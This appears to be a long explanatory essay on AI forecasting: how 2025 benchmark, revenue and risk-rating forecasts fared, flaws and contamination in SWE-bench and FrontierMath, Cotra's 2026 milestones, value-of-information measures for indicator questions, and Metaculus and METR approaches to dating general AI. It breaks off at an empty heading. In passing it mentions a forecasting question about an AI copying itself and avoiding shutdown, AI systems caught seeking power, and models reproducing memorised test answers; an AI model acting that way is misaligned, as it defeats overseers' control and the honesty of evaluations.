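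The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. The median forecast was roughly 30 points too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median was nearly perfect because of how many people happened to answer at each time. The later group also relied on OpenAI's own measurement of 24% for o3, while Epoch AI's tests, which decided the question, gave at most about 18.7%.

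### Why forecasters missed on Cybench and SWE-bench

Only a few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts. Some said the tasks looked hard, without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, since a model that does well at hacking contests may also be good at real attacks. But Anthropic published a result for Claude Opus 4.5. According to Planned Obsolescence, forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra's blog, the model solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic had rebuilt.

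The starting score was also too low. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecaster expected a gain of 27 points, which would have produced a forecast of 72% if added to 45%, halving the error.

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that coding suits models that reason step by step, that companies compete over this benchmark in particular, and that scores usually keep rising quickly to about 90% once they start to climb. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is puzzled that the score didn't get closer to 90%. The AI Futures Project had made the same mistake in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future. According to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario forecast a score of 85% for mid-2025, but the best actual score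 was 74.5%.

A misleading starting score explains some of this. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3 after giving the model five attempts at each problem and counting the best. Binksmith and colleagues accepted only single attempts, because a programmer at work can't check five fixes against the hidden tests and submit the one that passes. Under that rule, the record was 62% at the end of December 2024 and rose 19 points over the next year. Someone who started from 71.7% and forecast 88% expected a rise of 16 points, which was close to the actual rise, but their forecast was too high because their starting score was.

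### Risk ratings, revenue and public concern

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI rate a model medium or higher for cybersecurity risk? | Low | 60% | Yes |
| Will it rate one medium or higher for autonomy? | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Will it rate one high or higher for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk? | Medium | 30% | Yes |
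| Will it rate one high or higher for persuasion? | Medium | 40% | None |
| What will the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI be? | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| What share of Americans will name computers or technology as the country's most important problem? | About 0.45% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The persuasion question has no answer because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025 and stopped rating persuasion. The new system also defined the weapons category differently. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to call the weapons question ambiguous as well, but Epoch AI lists its final answer as Yes. The three median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time, but the average falls to 0.14 if the weapons question is excluded.

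Forecasters doubted that a model could give people with basic scientific training meaningful help in making such weapons. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 reached that level. But these questions are about what OpenAI will announce. OpenAI runs the tests, sets the thresholds and can change the categories, so a forecaster could correctly predict what a model can do and still get its rating wrong.

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. Annualized revenue is a month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which for a growing company is more than it earned that year. Some people may have forecast the year's total by mistake, but of the 33 who gave reasons, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the total. Cotra misread the question but later concluded that this hadn't affected her answer, because she had multiplied the starting figure by the growth she expected.

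That starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the three companies' revenue at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, so it grew about 4.8 times in 2025. The forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the figure in the survey. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give $22 billion, so a current starting figure might have removed a large part of the error, but certainly not all of it.

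Forecasters, by contrast, overestimated public concern about technology. The polling company Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. The forecasters expected many more people to mention technology than did, some because they thought AI would soon put people out of work.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of real-world effects were worse partly because good data to extrapolate was scarcer. This fits the revenue question, where the reports were irregular and months old, but not the Gallup question. That question had a monthly series that had barely moved, and extending it would have beaten the median forecast.

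### Early and late dates for general AI

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but neither group was clearly more accurate. The early group's accuracy score averaged −0.014 and the late group's 0.059, on a scale where higher was better and individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 39% of the time.

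AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for HLMI, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But the people who gave later dates were also about right on benchmarks, so the same reasoning would support their dates.

The two views can fit the same scores because people also disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and expects general AI to take decades. Someone with Erdil's view can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they have little to do with replacing workers. RE-Bench's tasks, for example, are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A score of 1.13 therefore doesn't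 show that AI can do an AI researcher's work.

### Errors in the tests

In 2024, OpenAI tried to clean up SWE-bench by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and it kept 500 for the Verified version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

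Most of the faulty tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. One checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem's description, so a program that fixed the bug with a differently named function would fail. Other tests checked for work beyond what was described. In one case, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

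If nobody could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the forecast of 88% could not have come true. That isn't a strict limit, though, because Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty problems were holding scores at about 80%, because earlier analyses put the error rate between 5% and 10%. OpenAI's audit makes that explanation much more plausible.

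Models can pass a faulty test if they have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these problems, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix for at least one problem, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's ID.

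The faulty tests lower scores and the memorised answers raise them, but OpenAI didn't measure either effect precisely enough to tell whether 80.9% is too high or too low. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In a later article on coding evaluations, OpenAI reported that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that it has since audited those problems too.

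FrontierMath also had errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrections and five removals among the 300 problems in the three original tiers, which the survey covered. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores were higher across the board on the new version but rankings were similar.

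The outcome of 40.7% therefore understated the best model's mathematical ability. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 57%, and the best model would have solved about 71% of the sound problems. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors may not have had this effect. Epoch AI's analyst had expected the score to pass 50% easily and considered even 75% reasonable. The analyst later blamed misjudgements about o3 and the problems' difficulty, but the benchmark's errors may also explain part of the gap. The survey's median forecast of 40% was very close to the published score but probably underestimated what AI could do.

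The OSWorld outcome of 72.6% isn't really comparable to the result for computer science students, who completed 72.4% of the original tasks. The maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the benchmark's tasks depend on live websites.

### Rules for a test that may be wrong

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey for 2026, and the prediction market Manifold copied some of its questions. The rules in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* deal with several of these problems. The index combines many benchmarks into one number. If Epoch AI revises its method, the latest official score counts. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, the judge may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. The judge may also adjust or disqualify a score substantially raised by training on the test problems, though Lifland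 has the final say.

Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* also counts replacement tests if they are clear successors of comparable difficulty.

Both questions also cap a system's spending at the estimated cost of paying people for the same result. Suppose a test has ten problems, and paying people to solve them would cost $10 for the first, $20 for the second and so on up to $100 for the tenth. If a system solves four, its budget starts with the cost of the four cheapest problems, which is $100. The most expensive of those four costs $40, so the rules add $40 for each of the six unsolved problems, bringing the budget to $340. A system that spent more would not count. Binksmith and colleagues used a similar rule in 2025 and marked o3's 24% on FrontierMath as unconfirmed because they could only guess what it had cost.

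These rules let a judge respond to faults that nobody foresaw, but forecasters have to guess how the judge will apply them, including how much contamination counts as "substantial". A stricter rule would name the version of the benchmark and fix a period for corrections. For example, the score on the named version could stand unless the benchmark's owner corrects more than 5% of the problems within six months of the closing date, in which case someone would regrade the winning system's saved answers. That period would have covered the FrontierMath corrections, which came five and a half months after the survey's closing date, but forecasters would have had to wait until July for their results. If the only aim is to compare forecasters, it would be reasonable to use the original score, since everyone was predicting the same number, and publish the corrected one beside it.

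### Cotra's milestones for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra, who had finished third in the 2025 survey, listed ten things that AI might do by the end of the year. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and the five harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) contains her review of them as of 13 August.

| Subject | Milestone at 80% | Status | Milestone at 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
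| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
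| Making games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably done | Make a game as good as a named favourite | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Disputed |

The olympiad milestone was easy to judge because several systems got full marks, but the mathematics paper was harder. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions over the summer, with proofs or counterexamples that software had checked, and Cotra at first thought this was enough. When she posted that on X, several people replied that AI couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. She now calls the milestone ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics. She thinks it might still be unmet under the strict wording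 at the end of the year. Her 20% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.64 if the milestone is judged met and 0.04 if not, so her score on it depends largely on whether "write a paper" includes writing well.

Separate milestones for proving an important theorem and for explaining it clearly would have avoided the dispute. An underspecified milestone can also change when it is restated. In January Cotra wrote of matching "a top player" at Slay the Spire 2, but in her August review she described the standard as a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is easier to match. The change did not affect the verdict because the programs she found were far from meeting either standard.

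It is unclear whether the birthday party milestone was met, because nobody seems to have documented a serious attempt. Benchmarks rarely have this problem, since companies run the popular ones on each new model. Cotra also relied heavily on two AI models, Fable and Sol, to judge the milestones, and they gave different answers about the party. Fable at first counted the four-minute video milestone as met, but when she asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

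Despite these difficulties, milestones described in words are useful because they cover abilities that no benchmark in the survey measured. AI could score 72.6% on OSWorld's short computer tasks in 2025, yet Cotra is confident that nobody had used AI to plan a whole wedding by August 2026. She attributes this to poor reliability and judgement, which matter more in long projects involving other people.

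Cotra's overall impression is that AI has been reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. She warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI.

In January the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154, and she expected it to reach 169 by the end of the year. At a steady rate, it would have reached about 164 by mid-September. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on 16 September, so the record had risen roughly 15% faster than she expected, assuming that Epoch AI hadn't rescaled the index in the meantime. The milestones had given her the impression of a larger surprise, but the 15% figure could change considerably if one model had been released a month earlier or later.

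The 2026 survey has no official results yet, but the same score is relevant to its question about the index. In April, Manifold's traders gave about a 73% chance that the year's highest score would be 170 or more. By mid-September, the record was 166.

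## Measuring how much an answer would tell us

A forecaster who learns a new benchmark score must decide how much to change her forecast for general AI. That is hard because people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) early did about as well on the 2025 survey's benchmark questions as people who expected it late. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) named "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" as one difficulty in forecasting threats to humanity. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have since tried to measure how informative a question is before anyone knows its answer.

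### From an indicator to a broad event

Let U be the broad event and C the indicator, which resolves sooner. A forecaster's probability for U has to equal the average of the two probabilities she would hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

Suppose she gives HLMI by 2045 a 40% chance. Indicator A is that a robot passes the laundry test in five unfamiliar homes before 2029. She gives this a 50% chance, and she would raise her forecast to 55% if it happened and lower it to 25% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because the average of 55 and 25 is 40. Her forecast will move by 15 points either way.

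Indicator B is that a large company replaces all its staff, including its directors, with machines before 2029 and stays in business. If that happened, she would raise her forecast from 40% to 90%, but she gives it only a 5% chance. If it doesn't happen, the equation puts her forecast at (0.40 − 0.05 × 0.90)/0.95, or about 37%. She has a 5% chance of moving up by 50 points and a 95% chance of moving down by less than 3, so the expected change is about 5 points.

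Question A is more informative than question B, although B is about a more dramatic event. Someone who follows B will most likely wait until 2029 to learn that something she never expected hasn't happened.

We can also use the equation to catch a common mistake. Someone whose forecast is 40% might say that B would raise it to 90% but that it would stay at 40% without B. The probability-weighted average of those two forecasts is 42.5%, so that should already be her forecast. The possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, have to cancel out.

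Dafoe's test for an indicator uses the reverse conditional probability, that of the indicator given the broad event. But if we know P(U) and P(C), we can calculate either set of probabilities from the other.

### The formulas

Counting points treats a rise from 15% to 18% as thirty times as important as a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, though the second doubles the probability. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, think the second change is often the more significant, and they use logarithms for that reason. McCaslin and colleagues do the same in *Conditional Trees*, with a measure from statistics called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If a forecast moves from *q* to *p*, the divergence is

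D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is zero if the forecast doesn't move. Otherwise, it is how much someone who now believes *p* expects their score to improve by reporting *p* instead of *q*, when forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits, the unit Christiano used to compare himself with Yudkowsky.

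The value of information (VOI) is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

No question can be worth more than a crystal ball that reveals whether U will happen. The value of the crystal ball is the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(U) = −P(U) log₂ P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log₂(1 − P(U))

The percentage of maximum is VOI divided by H(U). It is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about U that she expects the answer to remove. It does not depend on the base of the logarithms.

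At a probability of 40%, U has an entropy of 0.971 bits. A gives 0.066 bits of information about U if the answer is Yes and 0.072 if it is No, for an average of 0.069. B gives 0.794 bits if it happens but only 0.002 if it doesn't, for a weighted average of 0.042.

| | Indicator A | Indicator B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of Yes | 50% | 5% |
| Forecast for U after Yes | 55% | 90% |
| Forecast for U after No | 25% | 37% |
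| Expected change | 15 points | 5 points |
| Value of information | 0.069 bits | 0.042 bits |
| Percentage of maximum | 7.1% | 4.3% |

A scores three times as high as B in points but only about 1.7 times as high in bits, because the formula weights large changes more heavily. Even A, which moves her forecast by 15 points, would remove only about a fourteenth of her uncertainty, so a score of a few per cent is respectable.

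The same arithmetic applies to Christiano's forecast, which gave an olympiad gold an 8% chance. A gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, so to be consistent he had to lower it to about 23.7% if there was no gold. The expected change was 2.4 percentage points, and the question was worth about 0.8% of the maximum to him. He could expect to learn little from it, even though the gold, when it came, required a large change.

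### Asking experts for better questions

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviewing experts would produce more informative questions than those on forecasting websites. They used one broad event throughout, human extinction from AI by 2100, which they defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or its risks and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction. Most interviewees then brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely to happen by a date such as 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They chose the best event, estimated how much it would raise the probability, and did the same for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a branching diagram in which the probability of extinction depends on which earlier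 events have happened. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

A separate team turned the experts' ideas into 75 questions and wrote the resolution criteria. The team looked for ways each question could resolve wrongly and adjusted thresholds that made an answer too certain. One expert had worried about AI locking people out of control of their own lives in some area of administration. The team's version resolves Yes if any of five things happens before 2030. One is that AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election in a liberal democracy.

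Eight superforecasters then quickly rated the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. They gave 13 of the questions fuller ratings, for which the researchers recommended about 20 minutes each. They also rated ten questions from Metaculus and Manifold, chosen mainly because many people had forecast on them. Seven or eight people answered each question.

| Question | Source | Average percentage of maximum |
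|---|---|---|
| Will AI unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050, with an inadequate response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will AI pass the Turing test in the Kurzweil and Kapor bet before 2030? | Websites | 0.27% |
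| Will machines reach parity with human intelligence before 2040? | Websites | 0.14% |
| Will AI buy goods and services by itself on a large scale by 2030? | Interviews | 0.02% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten website questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions (*p* = .025; chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in forty). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = .10). Website questions about robot football, AI-made films and language models playing chess scored almost zero.

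### Revenue and the Turing test

The third and fourth questions in the table are about AI progress before 2030. One is about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind language models and most other modern AI. It resolves Yes if at least one of four market research firms reports that this revenue at least doubled over each two-year period from 2023 to 2030. The other is about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have bet on whether a machine will pass by 2029.

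On average, the superforecasters gave the revenue question a 33% chance of Yes and the Turing test question 43%. Both were uncertain enough to be worth asking. Continued doubling of revenue would make the superforecasters consider extinction 2.5 times as likely, on average, while a machine passing the test would make them consider it only 1.1 times as likely. One possible reason is that revenue can't keep doubling for years unless businesses hand over more and more work to AI, whereas a machine could talk like a human without being useful for much else.

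The experts also found the revenue question more informative (0.64% versus 0.15%), with five experts rating each question. But no difference between any two questions was statistically significant in either group, so this pair is better as an illustration than as evidence that revenue is the better indicator.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting websites don't select questions for how informative they are. People forecast an election because they care who wins. Of the five most popular questions on Metaculus in July 2024, only the one about AI winning gold at the olympiad seemed interesting mainly as an indicator.

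The comparison also somewhat favored the interview questions. The researchers picked most of the 13 interview questions because they had scored well in the quick ratings, but picked the ten website questions for their popularity. Two of the 13 came at random from the bottom half of the quick ratings, and they averaged 0.14% in the full ratings, barely above the website questions' average of 0.12%. So a good part of the advantage probably came from screening the questions, not just from interviewing experts. The best of the 265 website questions the researchers had collected might have done much better than the most popular ones.

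### What carries over to general AI

A forecaster can apply the same method to AI progress by replacing extinction with "HLMI by 2045", estimating the same three probabilities for each indicator and ranking the results. The warning about popularity probably applies too, since it doesn't depend on extinction.

A question's score depends on what is being forecast. Whether machines match human intelligence by 2040 is nearly the same question as when general AI will arrive, so its answer would settle much of a forecast about general AI. The superforecasters rated it at 0.14% for forecasting extinction because they doubted that such machines would kill everyone. Similarly, a chess or film question that is worthless for forecasting extinction might be of some use for forecasting general AI.

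Forecasters can disagree about whether an answer is good or bad news. One question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no general AI that passed tests of alignment (whether it does what people want). A Yes lowered the superforecasters' probability of extinction to 0.8 times its starting value, on average. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they took it as a sign that there would be no general AI at all. The experts took a Yes as bad news, and the question was their highest-rated, at 14.71%.

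Scores for separate questions also can't be added together, because the answers may overlap, as the tournament's four AI results did. To allow for this, seven of the superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions. They would consider extinction 10.7 times as likely as they did at the time if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did. Ten questions would have 1,024 combinations, so nobody could rate a long list of benchmarks this way.

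### How far to trust the ratings

With so few raters, one person can determine a question's score. The question about AI shutting people out of banking and voting averaged 3.55%, but one superforecaster's score was 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without this question, the average for the interview questions resolving by 2030 would fall by about a third. They would still have an advantage over the websites' questions, but a different question would come first.

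The same superforecaster's answers show that a rare event can be informative. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of this person's total extinction risk came from futures where the event happened first. By contrast, B's futures in the invented example contained only 4.5 of the 40 points for HLMI. A dramatic event is a better indicator when the broad event can't easily happen without it.

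Low probabilities make the ratings harder to give. The superforecasters' average forecast for extinction was 0.25%. If someone with that forecast thinks an indicator is 33% likely, they can't raise their forecast above 0.76% when it happens without contradicting themselves, because 0.33 × 0.76% already accounts for the whole 0.25%. People often broke this rule at first and had to be asked to revise their answers. Percentage of maximum makes it easier to compare people with high and low forecasts, but it doesn't help anyone tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.2% one.

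The starting probabilities weren't stable either. Between July 2023 and the survey about combinations in early 2024, one superforecaster went from 1% to 4.2% and another from 0.1% to 0.4%, while five didn't change theirs. News during those months or the exercise itself may have caused the changes. A fourfold rise is larger than the average effect of a Yes answer on all but two of the questions.

Will Aldred, a reader, raised a different problem in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The experts considered extinction more than twice as likely after certain alarming incidents as without them, yet such an incident might reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. Both can be true, because a conditional probability reflects what an event is evidence of as well as what it causes. Rosenberg and colleagues make the same point about regulation. New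 rules might make AI safer, but a forecaster who learns that a government has passed them may still become more worried, because something must have alarmed the government. A question with a high value of information can therefore be a bad guide to what anyone should do.

The method also takes a lot of work. Rating thirteen questions at 20 minutes each takes more than four hours per rater, in addition to the interviews and the writing. The experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions, so the researchers asked five colleagues who knew the experts' views to guess which questions the experts would value. One question from the bottom half of these quick ratings, about AI making purchases, later came second among the experts' questions for 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, or using language models to write and sort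 them.

All these ratings measure how much people expect to change their minds. The researchers hope to ask them again after 2030, when the first questions have resolved, to see whether their minds changed.

### A question for two people who disagree

Rosenberg and colleagues used the same formula in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned about it read, argued and made forecasts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were domain experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

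The broad event that the sceptics and the concerned group forecast was existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which includes both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

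The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two groups closer to agreement, and gave forecasts on the 33 most promising. In principle, a single question could resolve almost all of a disagreement. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, so they will agree almost completely once the answer is known.

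The real participants found no question that came close to this. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of one concerned participant and one sceptic, the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

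Each group had questions that its own members found informative. For at least half the people in each group, the best question was worth more than 5% of the maximum. But the groups mostly valued different questions. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about alignment research, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Both groups also gave high ratings to the question of whether people they respected would change their minds. That may be a good predictor, but only because those people would have learned something else by then, and it would be better to ask about that directly.

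The median participant in either group would learn surprisingly little from the answers to questions about ordinary progress, such as whether AI could write academic articles and popular apps by itself, or whether US economic growth averaged more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. This fits the earlier tournament, which found almost no correlation between how accurately people forecast the near future and what they believed about long-run risk.

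The sceptics' low forecasts also limited how much they could expect any question to change their minds. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise above 1%. Most of the narrowing in disagreement that such a person expects therefore has to come from the other side lowering its forecasts.

The main reason, though, is that the groups largely agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A benchmark score can't do much to settle that disagreement. It might help considerably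 more when two people disagree about when general AI will arrive, because benchmarks try to measure the abilities they would be arguing about.

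## From specific answers to a date for general AI

Forecasters have derived dates for general AI from narrower measures in two main ways. Some write a checklist of tests and estimate when one system will have passed them all. Others take a measure that has been rising steadily and work out when it will reach the level they think general AI would need. The main difficulty is deciding which tests to include or what level to require, since the arithmetic is easy in both cases.

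### Metaculus' checklist

By October 2025 about 1,700 people had forecast on a Metaculus question that Anthony (2020) wrote, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four things that a single system must do:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges can't tell from a person in typed conversation.
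- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande collection.
- Match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

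The system must also be "unified" enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or name the objects it sees during the game. This rules out four specialised programs packaged together. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system, or when its developers credibly state that it could do all four things. The question's author and two AI experts settle any dispute by majority vote.

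Because one system has to pass every test, the hardest or most neglected test sets the date. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 98% chance that a system will have passed the Winograd test by the end of 2027, a 95% chance for the SAT, a 90% chance for the Turing test and a 40% chance for the Atari game. Her probability that one system will have passed all four by then can't be above 40%, even if she becomes certain about the first three.

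The combined date can also be later than the date for any single test. If each of four tests has a 50% chance of being passed by 2028 and the tests are independent, the chance that all four will be passed by then is 1 in 16. If they all depended on the same advance, it would be 50%. The tests on Metaculus' list are probably somewhere between these two cases, since better language models help with three of them and may help less with the game.

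### Tests that nobody runs

Programs had passed 90% on Winograd schemas by 2019. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 that was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016. But the rule about training data is hard to apply to a model trained on much of the web. Its training data may well include more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't check. The rule made sense in 2020 as a guard against memorising, but it now makes the answer depend partly on records of the training data as well as on the model's ability.

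DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the Atari game in 2020, but it needed far more than 100 hours of practice and couldn't have answered an exam question. The companies with the most general models have little reason to go back to a game from the 1980s, so a forecaster has to guess whether anyone will try, as with Angry Birds. Someone also has to organise a suitable Turing test, with judges and human contestants.

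Accepting a developer's statement reduces the delay, because a lab could settle the question without running every test. But the lab still has to want to make the statement, and a lab with a capable model gains more from announcing a mathematical result than from announcing that the model could explore 24 rooms.

The median forecast moved later overall in 2025 and 2026:

| When forecast | Median date | Months away |
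|---|---|---|
| By February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | About 32 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | About 22 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 |

The last row comes from Metaculus' list of questions on AGI. So in July 2026, after a year of rapid progress on most benchmarks, forecasters thought weakly general AI was further away than they had the summer before.

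Most of the change in the forecast could have come from the passage of time, so it doesn't show that forecasters had lost confidence in AI. In July 2025 the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance of a qualifying system before 28 December 2025, 50% before 2 May 2027 and 75% before 9 May 2030. The first date passed without one. A forecaster who learned nothing else should have removed the 25% assigned to earlier dates and scaled up the rest, which would move her median to the old 62.5th percentile, somewhere in 2028.

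The median forecast on Metaculus' harder question about general AI, which includes robotics, moved earlier instead, from June 2033 (as of October 2025) to October 2032 (as of July 2026). If forecasters had come to expect slower progress in AI itself, both dates should have moved later.

### METR's time horizon

Benchmark scores can't rise above 100%, so tracking a trend requires a scale that models won't reach the top of as quickly. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

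METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do them as quickly as possible and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, though for some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates. It then runs the model six times on every task and checks for cheating.

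Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The curve can be written in terms of odds:

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^β

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 10 hours and β is 1, the odds of success on a 10-hour task are 1 to 1. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours. The 99% horizon would be about six minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

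Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

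*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) then used a larger set of tasks to re-estimate the horizons of 14 of the 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the recent trend was steeper.

### Extending the line

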